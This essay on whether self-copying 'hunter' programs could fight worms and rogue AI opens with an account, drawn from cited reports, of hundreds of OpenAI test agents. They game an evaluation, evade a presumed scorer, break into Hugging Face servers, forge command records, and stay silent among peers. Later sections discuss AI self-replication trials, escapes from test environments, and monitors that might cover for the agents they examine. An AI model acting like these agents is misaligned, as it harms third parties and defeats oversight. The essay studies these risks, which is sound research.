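### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, though OpenAI had not asked them to. They fit the definition of rogue AI, although they did not copy themselves. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) estimates that the attack might have cost between $150,000 and $1 million at consumer prices for AI models.

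*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. It reports what two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found during six days at OpenAI.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages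 by creating folders with long names.

About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way, so they spent the next several days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had not set up.

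The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Most of the agents were looking for information there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon the agents were running commands on the company's servers.

### Why no agent raised the alarm

The attack was an unplanned test of the idea that AI systems will keep one another in check. Hundreds of agents saw others breaking into a real company, and many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task or unethical. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

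Anderson wrote in late August that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the swarm. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for signs of this. They found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a person, but none did. One agent noticed exposed login details and decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

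Leech and Fraser write that around 50 agents declined to join the attack. They seem to have got this number by counting every agent outside the 90%, and some of those may have been busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that clearly refused. It called the attack malicious and stayed out, but told nobody.

This is far from what the optimists would expect. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the probability that none would do so is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. Either the chance was far below 1% or the agents were not independent, and probably both. Nearly all of them were copies of the same internal OpenAI model, with the same training and no obvious person to tell, so a reason for one to keep quiet was a reason for all of them. Adding more copies therefore raises the chance of a report much less than adding independent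 agents would.

Anderson's account suggests several reasons why these agents in particular might have failed to act. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so few, if any, uninvolved agents saw it. OpenAI also believes that training its agents to assist a coordinating agent made them more deferential to one another. For the test, the company had switched off its usual monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

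The agents could restrain each other when they had a procedure for it, and they had developed conventions for pausing shared work and vetoing plans. One agent with access to a stranger's email account asked on the message board whether it could write to the owner of a private data set. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed the message appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face login details. A different agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board, where most of the readers were taking part in the attack.

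Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, shut down at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think a process outside the group probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A report from an agent might not have been enough to stop them. According to Leech and Fraser, OpenAI had detected signs of trouble three times in the preceding weeks and had either dismissed them or failed to pass them on.

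The most damaging fact for the optimists is that the attacking agents were working for people, on tasks that OpenAI had given them, until they found the board and joined in. The number of friendly AI systems before a crisis may therefore be a poor guide to how many will still be friendly during it. Anderson does cite one 2026 study that found it easy, for now, to prevent bad behaviour from spreading between agents, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

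### Agents that people assign to the job

Unlike these agents, a hunter would have been told to hunt. Nobody had asked any of the 1,200 to watch the others, and OpenAI had given them no simple way to report what they saw. Their silence is good evidence against relying on AI systems to police one another unprompted, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave with clear orders, a person to report to and no task of its own to cheat on. Agents will act against other agents under some conditions. Anderson mentions an Anthropic experiment in which agents with conflicting assignments tried to shut one another down.

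The investigation itself is better evidence about assigned agents. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for Wijk and colleagues to read themselves, so they had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 of computing. They say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

The analysis agents also made errors and poor judgements that the investigators missed for some time. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

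About 5% of the attackers had been running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysts, so the investigators had to consider whether the analysts might cover for the agents they were examining. They noticed no specific case but were not confident they would have. The failures they did find look more like carelessness than disloyalty, which is mildly encouraging for the optimists. But while someone can correct a careless analyst's report, a careless hunter might already have deleted something by the time anyone notices the mistake.

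Forged records would also make hunting harder than this analysis. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found a way to run one command and make it look as though they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A rogue AI that was being hunted would have a much stronger reason to falsify the records on its machines, and would presumably make the forgeries harder to spot.

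Anderson recommends that AI monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from different families, so that the two are less likely to fail in the same way. A hunter could often meet this condition easily, because a rogue AI on stolen machines would most likely be an open-weight model, while the hunter's owners could use a proprietary one. Doing so would be harder if the rogue had escaped from the company that built the hunter.

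## The case against releasing hunters

The main argument of those who oppose self-copying hunters is that they are hardly ever needed. Copying makes a program harder to test, correct and recall, so a hunter should copy itself only if that lets it do something an ordinary program cannot. An administrator with a thousand computers, for example, can install an updater that stays on each one.

This argument applies to counter-worms and to both of RAND's designs. It hardly touches the FBI's Qakbot uninstaller, which did not copy itself.

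### Bontchev's objections and conditions

In 1994 Vesselin Bontchev, then a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, published the fullest list of objections to beneficial viruses. He had asked participants in an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea, and he sorted their answers into twelve groups, of which six were technical, four ethical or legal, and two psychological. He then worked out what a self-copying program would have to do to meet each objection.

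| Objection | What Bontchev would require |
|---|---|
| **Control:** the author cannot tell where it will spread | It installs itself only where the owner has sent a signed invitation |
| **Recognition:** antivirus software cannot tell good viruses from bad ones | It proves its identity with a digital signature and leaves other programs alone |
| **Waste:** it uses up memory, disk space and processor time | One copy per machine, at negligible cost |
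| **Bugs:** nobody can recall the faulty copies | Signed messages can update or end every copy |
| **Compatibility:** some programs stop working if a virus alters them | It is self-contained, and owners can read its specifications first |
| **Effectiveness:** an ordinary program could do the same job | It does only jobs that copying does better |
| **Unauthorised changes** to other people's data | The same signed invitation |
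| **Copyright:** altering a program may void the owner's right to support | It changes no program without explicit permission |
| **Misuse:** an attacker could add harmful code | The program and the machine each verify the other |
| **Responsibility:** virus writers will use it as an excuse | No easy answer, though laws and public condemnation would help |
| **Trust:** users feel they have lost control of their machines | A full record of what it did, and easy removal |
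| **Bad name:** people reject anything called a virus | Call it something else |

Bontchev thought that giving users control by having a virus ask their permission could be dangerous. The virus might reach a hospital computer that runs life-critical equipment and hold up an urgent program while it waits for an answer. If nobody is there to respond, a patient could die. He therefore wanted the computer's owner to request the program first. A company would publish its program in public repositories, and an administrator who wanted it would post a signed invitation. The nearest repository would send a copy only after receiving the invitation, and the machine would verify the copy's identity before letting it in.

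Bontchev considered the technical problems the easiest to solve. Effectiveness is harder than the others, because careful design cannot make copying useful for a job that doesn't require it, and he knew of few jobs that do. Cohen's maintenance virus failed on this point. Most machines already deleted their temporary files on a schedule, so sending copies around the network to do the same job only added traffic. The virus looked for a file with a particular name as an invitation, and it killed off copies that did too little work, but it had no way to prove its identity, and anyone could have altered it.

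Bontchev did accept one program, an antivirus package for a company network. Whenever a workstation logs in, the package checks its scanner version and offers a newer one if necessary. A user who refuses the update cannot use the network. The package copies itself to other computers, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, but Bontchev expected that most people would never think of it as one.

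Later designs met some of his conditions. Wifatch accepted only signed commands, and AntibIoTic's administrators could have stopped every copy. According to eWeek's *Security Experts Decry Good Worm*, Welchia was due to remove itself in 2004, but until then it scanned for other machines and used up bandwidth. All three would still have failed his test because they entered machines without permission. Kephart's "kill signal" required the owner's consent, but it lacked a settled defence against forgery.

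### Why permission makes a worm unnecessary

One proposal, Dave Aitel's "nematodes", did require a form of invitation. These worms would enter a machine only if it held a token allowing them in or if a central server approved. Weaver and Ellis (2006) reply in *White worms don't work* that an administrator who can put a token on a machine can just as easily install patch-management software, a small program that receives and applies fixes. Such software reaches exactly the machines that have it. It can also be faster than a worm, because it doesn't need to search for targets and all the machines can receive the same patch at once.

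Aitel also suggested giving each worm a map of the networks it was allowed to cross. Weaver and Ellis point out that many private networks use the same range of internal addresses. A worm carried to another company on somebody's laptop could therefore find addresses there that match its map and keep spreading. A worm can spread a mistake in its map to other machines, whereas a wrong entry in an ordinary scanner's list affects only the machines in that entry.

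Weaver and Ellis also tested whether a counter-worm could overtake a worm that was already spreading. Their simulation had 300,000 vulnerable computers, and each copy of the worm tried 200 random addresses a second, so the number of infections at first doubled about every 50 seconds. They released an equally fast counter-worm when the worm had infected 0.01% of the computers (30 machines). A worm starting from one computer reaches that point in about four minutes. In the median of 100 runs, the counter-worm saved less than 3% of the computers.

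Two worms that grow at the same rate stay in the same proportion, so a counter-worm that starts with one copy against 30 will end up with roughly one machine in 31. Even if both started at the same moment, the counter-worm would save only half the machines. Weaver and Ellis assumed the two worms spread equally fast because an attacker could copy any trick that made the counter-worm faster.

Nobody could launch a counter-worm by hand within four minutes of an outbreak, so a detector would have to launch one automatically. The best detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day.

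Schneier (2003), an American security expert, reached a similar conclusion by comparing worms with good ways of distributing software. A good system lets people choose what they want, adapts the installation to each machine, makes it easy to stop or undo, and keeps track of what is installed where. Each of these features makes a worm larger, slower or easier to notice, and therefore less effective as a worm. His list does not include a known source, which Bontchev's signatures would have provided.

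Schneier goes further than Bontchev, because he considers self-spreading "inherently bad" whatever the program does. That seems too strong. In 2008 he reprinted part of the essay in *Benevolent Worms* to answer work at Microsoft Research that he called a "stupid idea". Several readers objected that the researchers were studying how information spreads efficiently through a network, and had not proposed patching anyone's computer without consent. One reader suggested that computers pass signed patches to one another and install them only with the user's permission. This scheme would spread patches much as a worm spreads, but would meet most of Bontchev's conditions.

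Another reader thought that self-spreading patches might suit a very large server farm, where machines are added and removed so quickly that any map of the network is soon out of date. This is probably the best case for self-copying software on a network that somebody owns. Even there, each new machine could check for updates when it starts, much as Bontchev's workstations did when they logged in.

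The argument from need is therefore convincing for computers that somebody manages, but on neglected machines no one will install patch-management software or send an invitation. Weaver and Ellis can object only that entering those machines is a crime and that nobody can put a limit on the possible damage. Both objections are serious, but neither provides another way to clean the machines. Weaver and Ellis also concede that patch management cannot reliably remove an entrenched worm, since malware often disables the defences it finds.

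### What automatic updates took over

Automatic updates now do much of what people once wanted good worms to do. Schneier recommended them in 2003 for home users who could not look after their own computers. He expected updates to break some systems and predicted that somebody would eventually use them to install malware, but without them these computers would never be patched. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus White Knight or Red Queen* (2011) describes the automatic antivirus updates that Bontchev favoured as "pretty much how we do it now".

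Microsoft cleaned millions of computers infected with Blaster, the worm that Welchia was meant to remove, using a tool that did not copy itself. It released the tool in January 2004, five months after Blaster appeared. Virus Bulletin's *Waiting, reflecting and removing* (2004) reports 1.4 million downloads in the first few hours, mostly through Windows Update. According to TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*, Windows Update found more than 16 million infected computers and offered a patch and the tool, which users accepted on about 8 million of them. But the tool came far too late to stop the outbreak, and it left about half of the infected computers untreated.

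From January 2005 Microsoft sent out a more general removal tool every month. Microsoft's *Windows Malicious Software Removal Tool* (2024) reports that in its first 15 months the tool ran on at least 270 million computers and removed malware from 5.7 million of them. By comparison, Wifatch infected tens of thousands of devices. Of the 61 malware families the tool targeted, 41 became less common after Microsoft added them to its list, 21 of them by more than 75%. Some would probably have declined anyway, and there was no control group to show how many. About 150,000 of the computers the tool cleaned in March 2006, a fifth of that month's total, had needed cleaning before.

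Updates don't protect people who don't install them. Two years after Blaster appeared, it was still infecting new machines as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, the worm researcher Nazario blames a large group of Windows XP users who had neither installed the later service packs nor turned on automatic updates. Schneier's *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm* gives the industry's rule of thumb that a quarter of users install a patch on the first day, a quarter within a month, a quarter within a year, and a quarter never.

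Routers, cameras and video recorders are a harder problem, because often nobody is left to write the patch. Schneier says that a team designs such a device, then breaks up or moves on to another product. The chip maker is busy with its next chip, and the company whose name is on the box may only be a reseller. Some manufacturers go out of business while their products are still in use. Even when a patch exists, the device may be unable to receive it. In 2017 the Amnesia botnet used a flaw in video recorders that had been fixed a year earlier, but the recorders people already owned could not be updated.

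PC software makers improved partly because researchers embarrassed them by publishing their flaws. In *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure*, Schneier doubts this will work as well on the makers of cheap devices. He thinks patching will become less and less adequate, but sees nothing better to replace it.

A counter-worm could help with only some of these devices, because it can't install a patch that nobody wrote. Without a patch, it could still give roughly the temporary protection that Wifatch did. Some internet providers can update their customers' routers remotely and could do the same job without a worm, but Schneier says this is rare. So the opponents have no good solution for an abandoned camera with a default password, although protecting such devices is a much smaller job than the one people first proposed for good worms.

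### Preventing rogue AI or preparing to fight it

For rogue AI, opponents of hunters favor prevention. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options he studied for RAND would reliably stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world, because each depends on assumptions that probably would not hold. For example, if the United States shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, most people would be cut off, but a rogue AI could use the numerical addresses directly. An electromagnetic pulse might wreck the power grid, but a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse reaching the computers inside tenfold. He therefore considers it imperative to prevent such a crisis.

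That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because Vermeer had ruled out local measures from the start and didn't assess how well any method of prevention works. He also wants more research on responses, and joint planning between countries so that each could act quickly on its own territory. Weaver and Ellis, by contrast, wanted their colleagues to stop considering white worms.

Optimists reply that prevention will sometimes fail, and that people will then need a way to respond. Agents have already escaped on a small scale, from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026), a notice about these escapes, raises the possibility that such agents could stay active by moving between hosts on the internet. Prevention inside AI companies also does little about a model that anyone can download. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult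 but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stopping a dangerous AI when it tries to do harm would also protect people against criminals, hostile states and openly available models.

This is a good argument for having a response, but the response need not be a hunter. The post is about protecting infrastructure, which doesn't require releasing a program. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted better capabilities, more resilient systems and a detailed plan before any real crisis, and a government could provide all of these without a self-copying program. Clark's white blood cells would be hunters, but he doesn't explain why defences that stay in place would fail.

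The optimists would have to show that a hunter can remove an AI from machines where updates, network filters and hosting companies cannot, and that people can still stop the hunter afterwards. They would also have to account for the risk of keeping one ready, which is Bontchev's misuse objection applied to a far more capable program. A hunter/killer AI needs to be able to break into machines all over the world, so if someone stole it or a fault released it early, it could cause the kind of crisis it was built to end.

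An example with invented numbers shows how safe a hunter would have to be. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic escape is 1%, and a hunter would stop one such escape in ten. Having the hunter ready would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth having only if its own chance of causing a similar catastrophe is below 0.1%. Halving the chance of an escape would lower the risk by 0.5 points, five times as much.

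If prevention cannot make an escape much less likely than it is now, perhaps because capable models are already free to download, preparing a response becomes more valuable by comparison. Opponents of releasing hunters would then also have to show that measures that don't copy themselves can shut down a rogue AI's copies faster than it makes new ones, including the copies on machines that nobody maintains.

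## Speed: can a hunter catch a replicator?

Worms grow by doubling, so each minute of delay in releasing a hunter multiplies the head start it has to overcome. The doubling time varies enormously from one worm to another.

Code Red infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute at its peak, according to CAIDA (2001), a San Diego research group that measures internet traffic. Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. CAIDA found that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but CAIDA reports that Slammer still infected at least 75,000 machines.

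The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* explain why Slammer could try addresses faster than Code Red. Code Red sent a request to a random address and waited for an answer, which usually didn't come, so each copy tried only about six addresses a second. Slammer didn't wait for a reply, so it sent its attack as fast as the machine's connection allowed, which was 280 addresses a second on a slow connection and 28,000 on a fast one.

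A one-minute delay at the start would therefore leave a hunter facing 2% more infected machines with Code Red, but about 130 times as many with Slammer.

### The race for open machines

Suppose that *N* machines share a weakness. The worm has infected *I* of them, the hunter has reached *H* of them and closed the hole, and *S* are still open. Each copy of either program tries addresses at random, and would take *β* machines an hour if all of them were open. Only a fraction *S*/*N* are, so the two programs spread at these rates:

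d*I*/d*t* = *β* × *I* × *S*/*N*

d*H*/d*t* = *β* × *H* × *S*/*N*

The worm and the hunter both grow at a rate of *βS*/*N* per copy, so they always grow by the same percentage and the ratio of *H* to *I* never changes.

If *N* is 350,000, roughly the number of machines Code Red infected, and somebody releases 10 hunters when the worm has infected 10,000 machines, the worm has a thousand copies for every hunter. That ratio is the same when the open machines run out, so the hunter protects about 350 machines.

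A hunter that spreads *k* times as fast grows by the *k*th power of the worm's growth. At double speed, for example, it grows a hundredfold while the worm grows tenfold. But a worm that already has 10,000 of 350,000 machines can grow at most 35-fold, so the hunter can grow at most 35², or 1,225-fold. In fact it does slightly worse than that:

| Hunter's speed compared with the worm's | Machines protected | Share of all machines |
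|---|---|---|
| Same | 350 | 0.1% |
| 2 times | 11,500 | 3% |
| 3 times | 120,700 | 34% |
| 5 times | 272,900 | 78% |
| 10 times | 321,800 | 92% |

Doubling the hunter's speed helps little this late, but making it ten times as fast as the replicator is almost enough to beat it. Releasing more copies at the start helps less than extra speed. At equal speed, the defenders would need to release 10,000 hunters at once to save half of the remaining machines.

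The simulation by Weaver and Ellis, described earlier, fits this model closely. They also released the counter-worm later, at 0.1%, 1% and 10% infection, and the effect was negligible each time.

### A hunter that can enter infected machines

The result changes completely if the hunter can also remove the worm from machines it has infected and keep it out afterwards. The hunter then has *S* + *I* machines to take instead of *S*, and since *S* + *I* is the same as *N* − *H*, its rate of spread becomes

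d*H*/d*t* = *β* × *H* × (*N* − *H*)/*N*

The worm no longer appears in this equation, so neither its speed nor its head start affects how long the hunter takes. The ratio of protected to unprotected machines grows exponentially. Suppose the hunter starts on 0.1% of all machines and doubles hourly at first. To hold 99% of them, it must raise the ratio from 1 to 999 to 99 to 1, an increase of about 98,900 times. That is 16.6 doublings, so the hunter needs about 17 hours.

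The 10 hunters in the earlier example would need about 22 hours. They would clean up the outbreak but do little to prevent it, because the worm keeps growing until there are as many hunters as open machines. If both programs double hourly at first, that happens after about ten hours, when 94% of the machines are infected. A worm that steals passwords or encrypts files would have done most of its damage by then.

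A late hunter has to be able to enter infected machines, and the worm's author can often prevent that by closing the hole the worm used. Weaver and Ellis wrote in 2006 that attackers already did this as standard practice, to keep rivals from taking their machines. They had also heard of attackers patching other, unrelated holes. Administrators have to test whether a patch will break anything, but attackers have little reason to care, so they may patch more thoroughly.

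Sometimes a worm closes the hole by accident. Slammer, and Blaster on Windows 2000, left the attacked program unable to accept another attack. A hunter that relies on the same weakness can then only compete with the worm for machines that are still open, with the results shown in the table. To get into an infected machine, it needs a second weakness that the worm's author does not know about, or a flaw in the worm itself.

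Two of the approaches described earlier avoid this problem, so they can start late and still clean infected machines. Police who seize a control channel use a connection that the malware keeps open for its operator. Software that the owner installed beforehand is already on the machine and can act unless the worm has disabled it.

### What the published simulations found

The model assumes that only a shortage of machines to take over slows the programs down. In *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy tested a similar model on a simulated network with limited bandwidth. The network had 1,000 vulnerable machines, the worm had Slammer's packet size, and the hunter could clean infected machines and protect those still vulnerable.

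Even when the hunter started at the same moment as the worm and spread at the same speed, the worm infected a total of up to 35% of the machines. The equations alone, which leave out the network, give 1 − ln 2, or about 31%. A hunter twice as fast cut the figure to 2%. Because this worm took only seconds to spread, the hunter had to start within half a second of the worm to keep total infections below half.

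Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy also let the programs concentrate their attempts on nearby addresses, which wastes fewer of them. Only a tenth of all addresses were in use in these runs. A hunter that searched mostly nearby limited a randomly searching worm to about 2% of the machines. When the worm also made half its attempts nearby, the hunter could limit it to 80% at best. This supports Weaver and Ellis's assumption that the two sides will be about equally fast.

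Building the hunter from the worm itself can reduce the delay. *WORM vs. WORM* (Castaneda, Sezer and Xu, 2004) proposes a method for turning a captured worm into one that removes the original. They simulated the method on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer with several ways of spreading, and report that it was effective but had important limitations. A converted worm keeps some of the original's method of attack, so it looks for the same machines and probably spreads at about the same speed. It will also fail on machines where the original has closed the security hole that both worms use.

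An AI worm might be easier to convert into a hunter. In the Palisade trial across four countries, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so anyone who captured a copy could in principle replace the prompt with an instruction to hunt. It is unclear whether the model would then hunt competently.

*Comparing passive and active worm defenses* (Liljenstam and Nicol, 2004) compared counter-worms with network filters that recognise and block a worm's traffic. Filters did better if enough networks used them. With patchier coverage, or filters that blocked addresses instead of content, a counter-worm could do better if released quickly and aggressively enough. In another comparison, cited by Shakkottai and Srikant in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, filters matched a patching worm only once they covered 89% of hosts.

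Shakkottai and Srikant's work suggests that defenders can spread a patch at the speed of self-copying software without breaking into machines. They modelled a worm like Code Red and 360,000 machines whose owners had subscribed to a patching service. If a fixed set of servers hands out the patch, the worm reaches about 200,000 machines in seven hours and takes about 25 hours to remove, even when each server can deliver 300 patches in the time an infected machine takes to infect one other. If patched machines pass the patch on to others at just twice the worm's speed, infections peak at around 1,000 and the worm is gone in about five hours.

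The same power law explains this. If both start from a few copies, a hunter that spreads twice as fast as the worm reaches *N* machines when the worm has reached about the square root of *N*, or 600 machines when *N* is 360,000. Shakkottai and Srikant assume that the patch is ready while few machines are infected and that infected machines will still install it, which an entrenched worm might prevent. The poor result for servers also assumes there are few of them. A company that could send the patch to every subscriber at once would beat both methods.

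Starting early requires detecting the worm early. Shakkottai and Srikant estimate that defenders would have to monitor about 28,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines to detect it within 1.4 hours.

### What the race costs in traffic

In a later paper, *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, Nicol and Liljenstam prove that the active defences they studied can be ranked strictly by how well they fight a worm. They also compare the total bandwidth that the worm and the defence use and the peak scanning rate, since a defence that saves many machines may still overload the network. They think such defences may be usable on networks that a company or government agency owns.

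In the model, 350,000 machines infected with Code Red, each trying six addresses a second, make about 2.1 million attempts a second at the peak. A counter-worm that scans at the same speed doesn't change that peak, because each machine runs one program or the other. A counter-worm that scans ten times as fast raises it to about 21 million. Nearly all of those attempts are wasted, because only about one internet address in 12,000 would belong to a vulnerable machine.

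This advantage was not available against Slammer. After three minutes the worm was making more than 55 million attempts a second, and its growth slowed because parts of the network had no bandwidth left. A counter-worm would have had to share the same congested links. Weaver and Ellis say that one released alongside Slammer would have been just as disruptive while it spread, and that a version designed to avoid congestion would have been considerably slower. A counter-worm can even cause more congestion than the worm it removes, as Welchia did.

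Peer-to-peer patching among subscribers needs no random scanning, so it uses little bandwidth beyond the patches themselves. Honeypots, or decoy machines, also need no random scanning. *Disabling Worms With Honeypots and Active Immunization* (Provos, 2004) describes honeypots that wait for infected machines to contact them and then immunise those machines. This is close to the version of CRClean that does not copy itself.

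If a worm picks addresses at random, it is as likely to hit a given decoy as a given open machine. Infections therefore start to fall once decoy addresses outnumber open machines, assuming that every contact with a decoy leads to a cure. For Code Red, that would take about 360,000 addresses, less than a hundredth of a percent of the internet's total at the time. The decoys can be set up before the outbreak, so the worm gets no head start, but they still need a way into the machines that contact them.

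### A replicator that takes days to double

Anthropic's researchers expect an AI replicator running on cheap household devices to take days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would become 10,000 in about 40 days. The Code Red worm would have taken about eight hours at its early rate, and Slammer about two minutes.

If the doubling time were measured in days, people could take part in the response. The FBI began removing Qakbot four days after a judge approved the plan, and in four days this replicator would grow only about 2.5-fold. People would still have to act quickly, though. Microsoft took about five months to release its removal tool for Blaster, long enough for about 50 doublings.

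Such a slow replicator would also make the race for open devices much easier to win. Suppose it has infected 10,000 of 350,000 devices when somebody releases 10 hunters that double every hour, 72 times as fast as the replicator. Even if the hunters cannot enter infected devices, the replicator gets only about 1,600 more before the open ones run out. But defenders might not need a self-copying program. Schneier quotes a rule of thumb that half of users install a patch within a month, while a manufacturer that can push updates to its devices could patch them in a day. Hunters would have an advantage mainly on devices that nobody updates.

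AI replicators may be faster on better hardware. The three copies in the Palisade trial took about 54 minutes each. If every copy made one attempt every 54 minutes and succeeded 6–33% of the time, the success rate of self-copying Qwen models in tests by Air and colleagues, the number of copies would double every two to eleven hours. This calculation favors the replicator because it assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs and no time spent looking for them.

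The Toronto worm did not grow exponentially even under favourable conditions. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that it spread to about 20 of 33 machines in seven days. It spread at a steady rate at first, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. A steady rate helps a hunter that starts late, because each day of delay adds the same number of infections instead of multiplying them. But a network of 33 machines is too small to show how the worm would grow on a large one.

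A worm's author can use the same tricks for speed as a counter-worm's author, but an AI hunter and an AI worm may both be limited by how fast their models can reason. An attacker using stolen devices cannot match the computing power of a defender's data centre, which makes the tenfold advantage in the table more plausible for AI than it ever was for Code Green. Faster reasoning helps only if reasoning is the bottleneck, rather than copying files or waiting for a slow device to respond.

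### When the target adapts, hides or varies

The model assumes that cleaning each infected machine is the same task. If an AI worm's copies differ from machine to machine, as the Palisade copies did, the hunter has to investigate each machine separately, which lowers its *β*. A lower *β* alone only delays the cleanup, as long as the worm cannot get back in. A cleaning hunter that doubles every two hours instead of every hour then takes 33 hours instead of 17.

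A worm that can reinfect cleaned machines is a much bigger problem. The Toronto worm did not depend on a single weakness, so surviving copies could reinfect a cleaned machine, although nobody cleaned any during the experiment. Its copies also shared the passwords they found, and when one copy failed to break into a machine, others tried again with different plans.

Suppose the worm retakes protected machines at a rate *α*, while the hunter cleans infected ones at the rate *β*. Once no open machines are left, the hunter gains ground at

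d*H*/d*t* = (*β* − *α*) × *H* × *I*/*N*

If the two rates are equal, neither side ever gains on the other. If the hunter is 10% faster, it eventually wins, but it would take ten times as long as before, about a week instead of 17 hours, to go from 0.1% to 99% of the machines. If the worm is faster, the hunter loses every machine it has protected.

An AI worm can also break the assumption that worms search at random. The Toronto worm's copies reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and skipped machines they already held. They therefore wasted fewer attempts than Code Red, and they might learn to avoid decoys. A replicator does not always have to copy its weights from one victim to the next, either. In a minority of successful runs in the Palisade tests, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face without being prompted to. This avoids a large transfer between infected machines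 that a defender might notice, but a hosting company could block the download.

Finally, a copy that stops attacking and waits is much harder for a hunter to find. In the worked example, a hunter that has taken 99% of the machines has left 3,500 infected. A partial clean-up achieves more against a replicator that doubles slowly. If the cleaned machines are still vulnerable, a worm as fast as Code Red could recover from a 99% loss in about four hours, while a replicator that doubles every three days would need about 20 days. That might be long enough to find more of the hidden copies or fix the machines by other means.

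## Error: harm done by hunters and mistaken targets

A hunter that spreads fast enough to overtake a worm spreads its own faults just as fast. The best-documented case is Welchia, also called Nachi, which somebody released to remove the Blaster worm. Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003 and entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. Welchia followed a week later and used the same flaw. Weaver and Ellis judge that Welchia disrupted networks far more than Blaster did.

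### What Welchia did on each machine

Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, describes how the worm worked:

1. An infected computer sends out pings, short messages that ask whether a machine is there. When a machine answers, Welchia attacks it through Blaster's flaw or through an older one in Microsoft's web server software.
2. The new copy quits if Welchia is already on the machine.
3. Otherwise it installs two background services, with descriptions copied from real Windows services so that they look legitimate.
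4. It stops any running program called "msblast" and deletes Blaster's file.
5. It checks the date, and removes itself if the year is 2004.
6. If Microsoft's patch for Blaster's flaw is missing, it downloads and installs it.
7. It opens a port, through which new victims can connect back to it, and starts sending pings.

The worm also restarted the computer so that the patch would take effect, as Naraine (2003), in *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, reports.

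Some of these steps were less effective than they seem. Welchia identified Blaster only by its file name, so it would have missed variants that used other names, such as teekids.exe. It also didn't download a patch for the web server flaw, so servers it had entered through that flaw remained vulnerable.

Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* explains that Welchia installed the patch improperly, which could leave the computer open to the same attack and interfere with a proper installation later. Microsoft told Windows XP users to delete the record of Welchia's patch before installing a proper one. The alert gave no figure for how often the patch failed.

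Weaver and Ellis say that Welchia left a back door, while Griffith describes the port it left open as a way for new victims to reach the worm. Griffith's reading fits the worm's design better, but the port was a risk either way. A security manager at iDefense told Naraine that an attacker might exploit it.

Most of the damage came from Welchia's pings. Weaver and Ellis write that Blaster scanned slowly, whereas Welchia's faulty scanner flooded the local network. NANOG's *Increase in traffic to/from DSL subs since August?* (2003), from a mailing list for network operators, mentions infected machines that each sent more than 500,000 pings an hour, or about 100 kilobits a second at 92 bytes a ping. Not counting replies, one such machine could fill a 56-kilobit office line almost twice over, and a hundred could saturate a 10-megabit network.

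### Who lost service

The US Navy's shore network had escaped Blaster because the Navy had updated its antivirus software to recognise that worm, but the software did not recognise Welchia. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), web services on 50,000 PCs almost stopped. Because faulty patches had caused trouble before, the Navy had spent a month testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it that week.

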